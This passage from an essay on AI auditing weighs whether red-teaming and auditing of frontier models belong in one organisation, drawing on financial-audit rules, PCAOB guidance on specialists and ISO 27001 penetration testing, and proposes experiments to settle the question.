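| Separate organisations | A red team that publishes its own report | Mostly the reader | The red team and the auditors examine different versions of the model |
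| One organisation | The auditors' colleagues | The auditors | The auditors are too kind to their colleagues |
| Commissioning | A red team that the auditors choose and instruct | The lead auditor | The lead auditor accepts a report without understanding it |

Commissioning is the best of the three options in principle, because the lead auditor is answerable for the result and has no colleagues to protect. But the lead auditor may be unable to use their authority over the specialists they commission. PCAOB staff warn in *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) that a specialist's work is often not entirely transparent to the auditor, who may lack both full access to it and the knowledge to understand it.

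Brundage and colleagues mention an extreme version, in which the lead auditor is a "front" for a subcontractor who does all the real work. A lead auditor could reduce this danger by employing at least one experienced red-teamer to question the hired team, for instance about which attacks it didn't try and why it stopped.

### What financial auditors may not sell

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse, bars auditors of listed companies from selling their audit clients certain other services, such as bookkeeping, designing financial information systems and valuing assets. Auditors who provided these services would later have to audit their own work.

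Yet an audit firm may employ valuation experts to help it check a client's figures. The PCAOB distinguishes specialists who help the company prepare its accounts from those who help the auditor obtain and evaluate evidence. The same person could be qualified to do either, so the rule depends on whom the work is for.

That distinction is useful for AI. A red team that attacks a model to help the developer strengthen it has helped to build the product, and its employer shouldn't then audit the result. If the red team attacks the same model to help auditors decide whether to believe the 41% figure, it is gathering evidence for the audit. By this logic, one organisation may employ both red-teamers and auditors, provided it doesn't sell red-teaming to the developers it audits. Brundage and colleagues want a similar boundary between audits and other services, such as consulting.

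The comparison fails in some respects. An actuary's estimate of a company's pension costs follows from data, assumptions and a method. The PCAOB doesn't require auditors to repeat a company specialist's work, because they can examine those three things instead. An attack can also fail because the attackers didn't think of something, and no list of assumptions would include what they missed. Professional qualifications are also less useful for choosing a red-teamer than for choosing an actuary.

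A strict ban could also leave some developers with no auditor. A listed company can hire one large accounting firm to audit it and another to advise it. In frontier AI, far fewer assessors have experts in a given danger, so a developer that hires one or two of them to help fix its models could rule out every suitable auditor.

The PCAOB's rules are still helpful when auditors have to use tests that the developer ran itself. In an example from the PCAOB's staff, an oil company employs an engineer to estimate its reserves, and much of the engineer's pay depends on the company's earnings. The auditor needs stronger evidence for this estimate than for one from an expert over whom the company has little influence. By the same reasoning, auditors should be more suspicious of a safety test if the testers' bonuses depend on an early launch.

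### Break-ins and certificates

Computer security is a better example of separation. Under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, a certifier examines how a company identifies and handles its security risks. Penetration testers, often from another firm, try to break in. The company can repair the flaws they find and show the certifier the test report and the repairs. The certifier can see how long a flaw was left open without knowing how to exploit it.

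This arrangement works because a certificate covers how the company manages security and doesn't guarantee that nobody can break in. A comparable claim in AI would be "we test every model and act on the results", which auditors could check with very little skill at attacking models. But the invented developer claims that its model stayed below a threshold despite the developer's best elicitation. The quality of the attack is part of that claim, so auditors have to consider it.

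Repairs to a language model are also harder to confirm than repairs to ordinary software. An attack on ordinary software often works every time until the company fixes the flaw, so a single retest can be convincing. An attack on a language model might succeed in only 10% of attempts. Even if the repair did nothing, all ten attempts in a retest would fail about 35% of the time (0.9^10). An auditor who knows little about testing models could then wrongly conclude that the developer had solved the problem.

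The Frontier Model Forum instead separates examining models from examining companies. It distinguishes third-party assessments of models from "broader AI auditing practices" and from checks of legal compliance. These assessments include both confirming a developer's tests and attacking the model, and the Forum says developers may combine the two.

This makes sense for the invented claim, because the people who check the test logs and those who attack the model have to understand the same test. It works less well for deciding whether managers ignored an awkward result, because that takes knowledge of both the test and the company. The Forum's members are AI developers, who may prefer outsiders to examine only their models.

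### What would settle the disagreement?

Shlegeris may disagree less with Brundage and colleagues than it seems, because the need for new evidence depends on the conclusion being assessed. One more test may add little to an assessment of a whole company, but it can add a lot to an assessment of the invented claim. Suppose the records make each of the claim's first four conditions 95% likely, and the auditors think there is a 60% chance that the elicitation was good enough. If the conditions are independent, the whole claim has about a 49% chance of being true. Even perfect records could raise that only to 60%. If a strong new attack also fails to push the score over the threshold, and the auditors' confidence in the elicitation rises to 90%, the chance that the whole claim is true rises to about 73%.

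Researchers could measure how often new evidence changes auditors' conclusions by asking strong red teams to test 20 claims that auditors had accepted from records alone. If the attacks overturned one claim, Shlegeris's view that most facts can come from companies would look sound. If they overturned eight, auditors would need to attack models routinely or commission someone else to do it.

People also disagree about whether someone without attacking skill can judge an attack. An experiment could test this with old red-teaming reports, some from teams that had found nearly everything the model could do and others from teams whose scores a later team easily beat. Experienced auditors and red-teamers would read the reports without knowing which were which. If the auditors spotted the weak tests about as often as the red-teamers did, the jobs could safely go to different people. If the auditors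 did little better than chance, every audit team would need someone who had attacked models.

Commissioning a red team might work even then, because an auditor could measure the team by how many planted flaws it found, without having to understand its methods. If teams that found more planted flaws also found more real ones, the lead auditor would need less skill at attacking models.

The remaining dispute is whether one organisation can do both jobs if its red team and auditors have separate staff, managers and budgets. Congress didn't trust such separation to protect an audit when the same firm also sold the client certain services, but it let audit firms employ their own specialists. That suggests separation is more likely to fail when the red team earns money from the developer than when it works only for the auditors.

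This could also be tested. An organisation's auditors would rate a series of attacks by its own red team, and outside auditors would rate the same attacks from the same transcripts, without knowing who had carried them out. If the organisation's auditors found 80% of the attacks adequate and the outside auditors only 50%, the separation between its auditors and its red team would not be working, and the organisation should let someone else judge its red team. If the ratings were about the same, there would be much less reason to require separate organisations to do the two jobs, particularly while so few people can do either.
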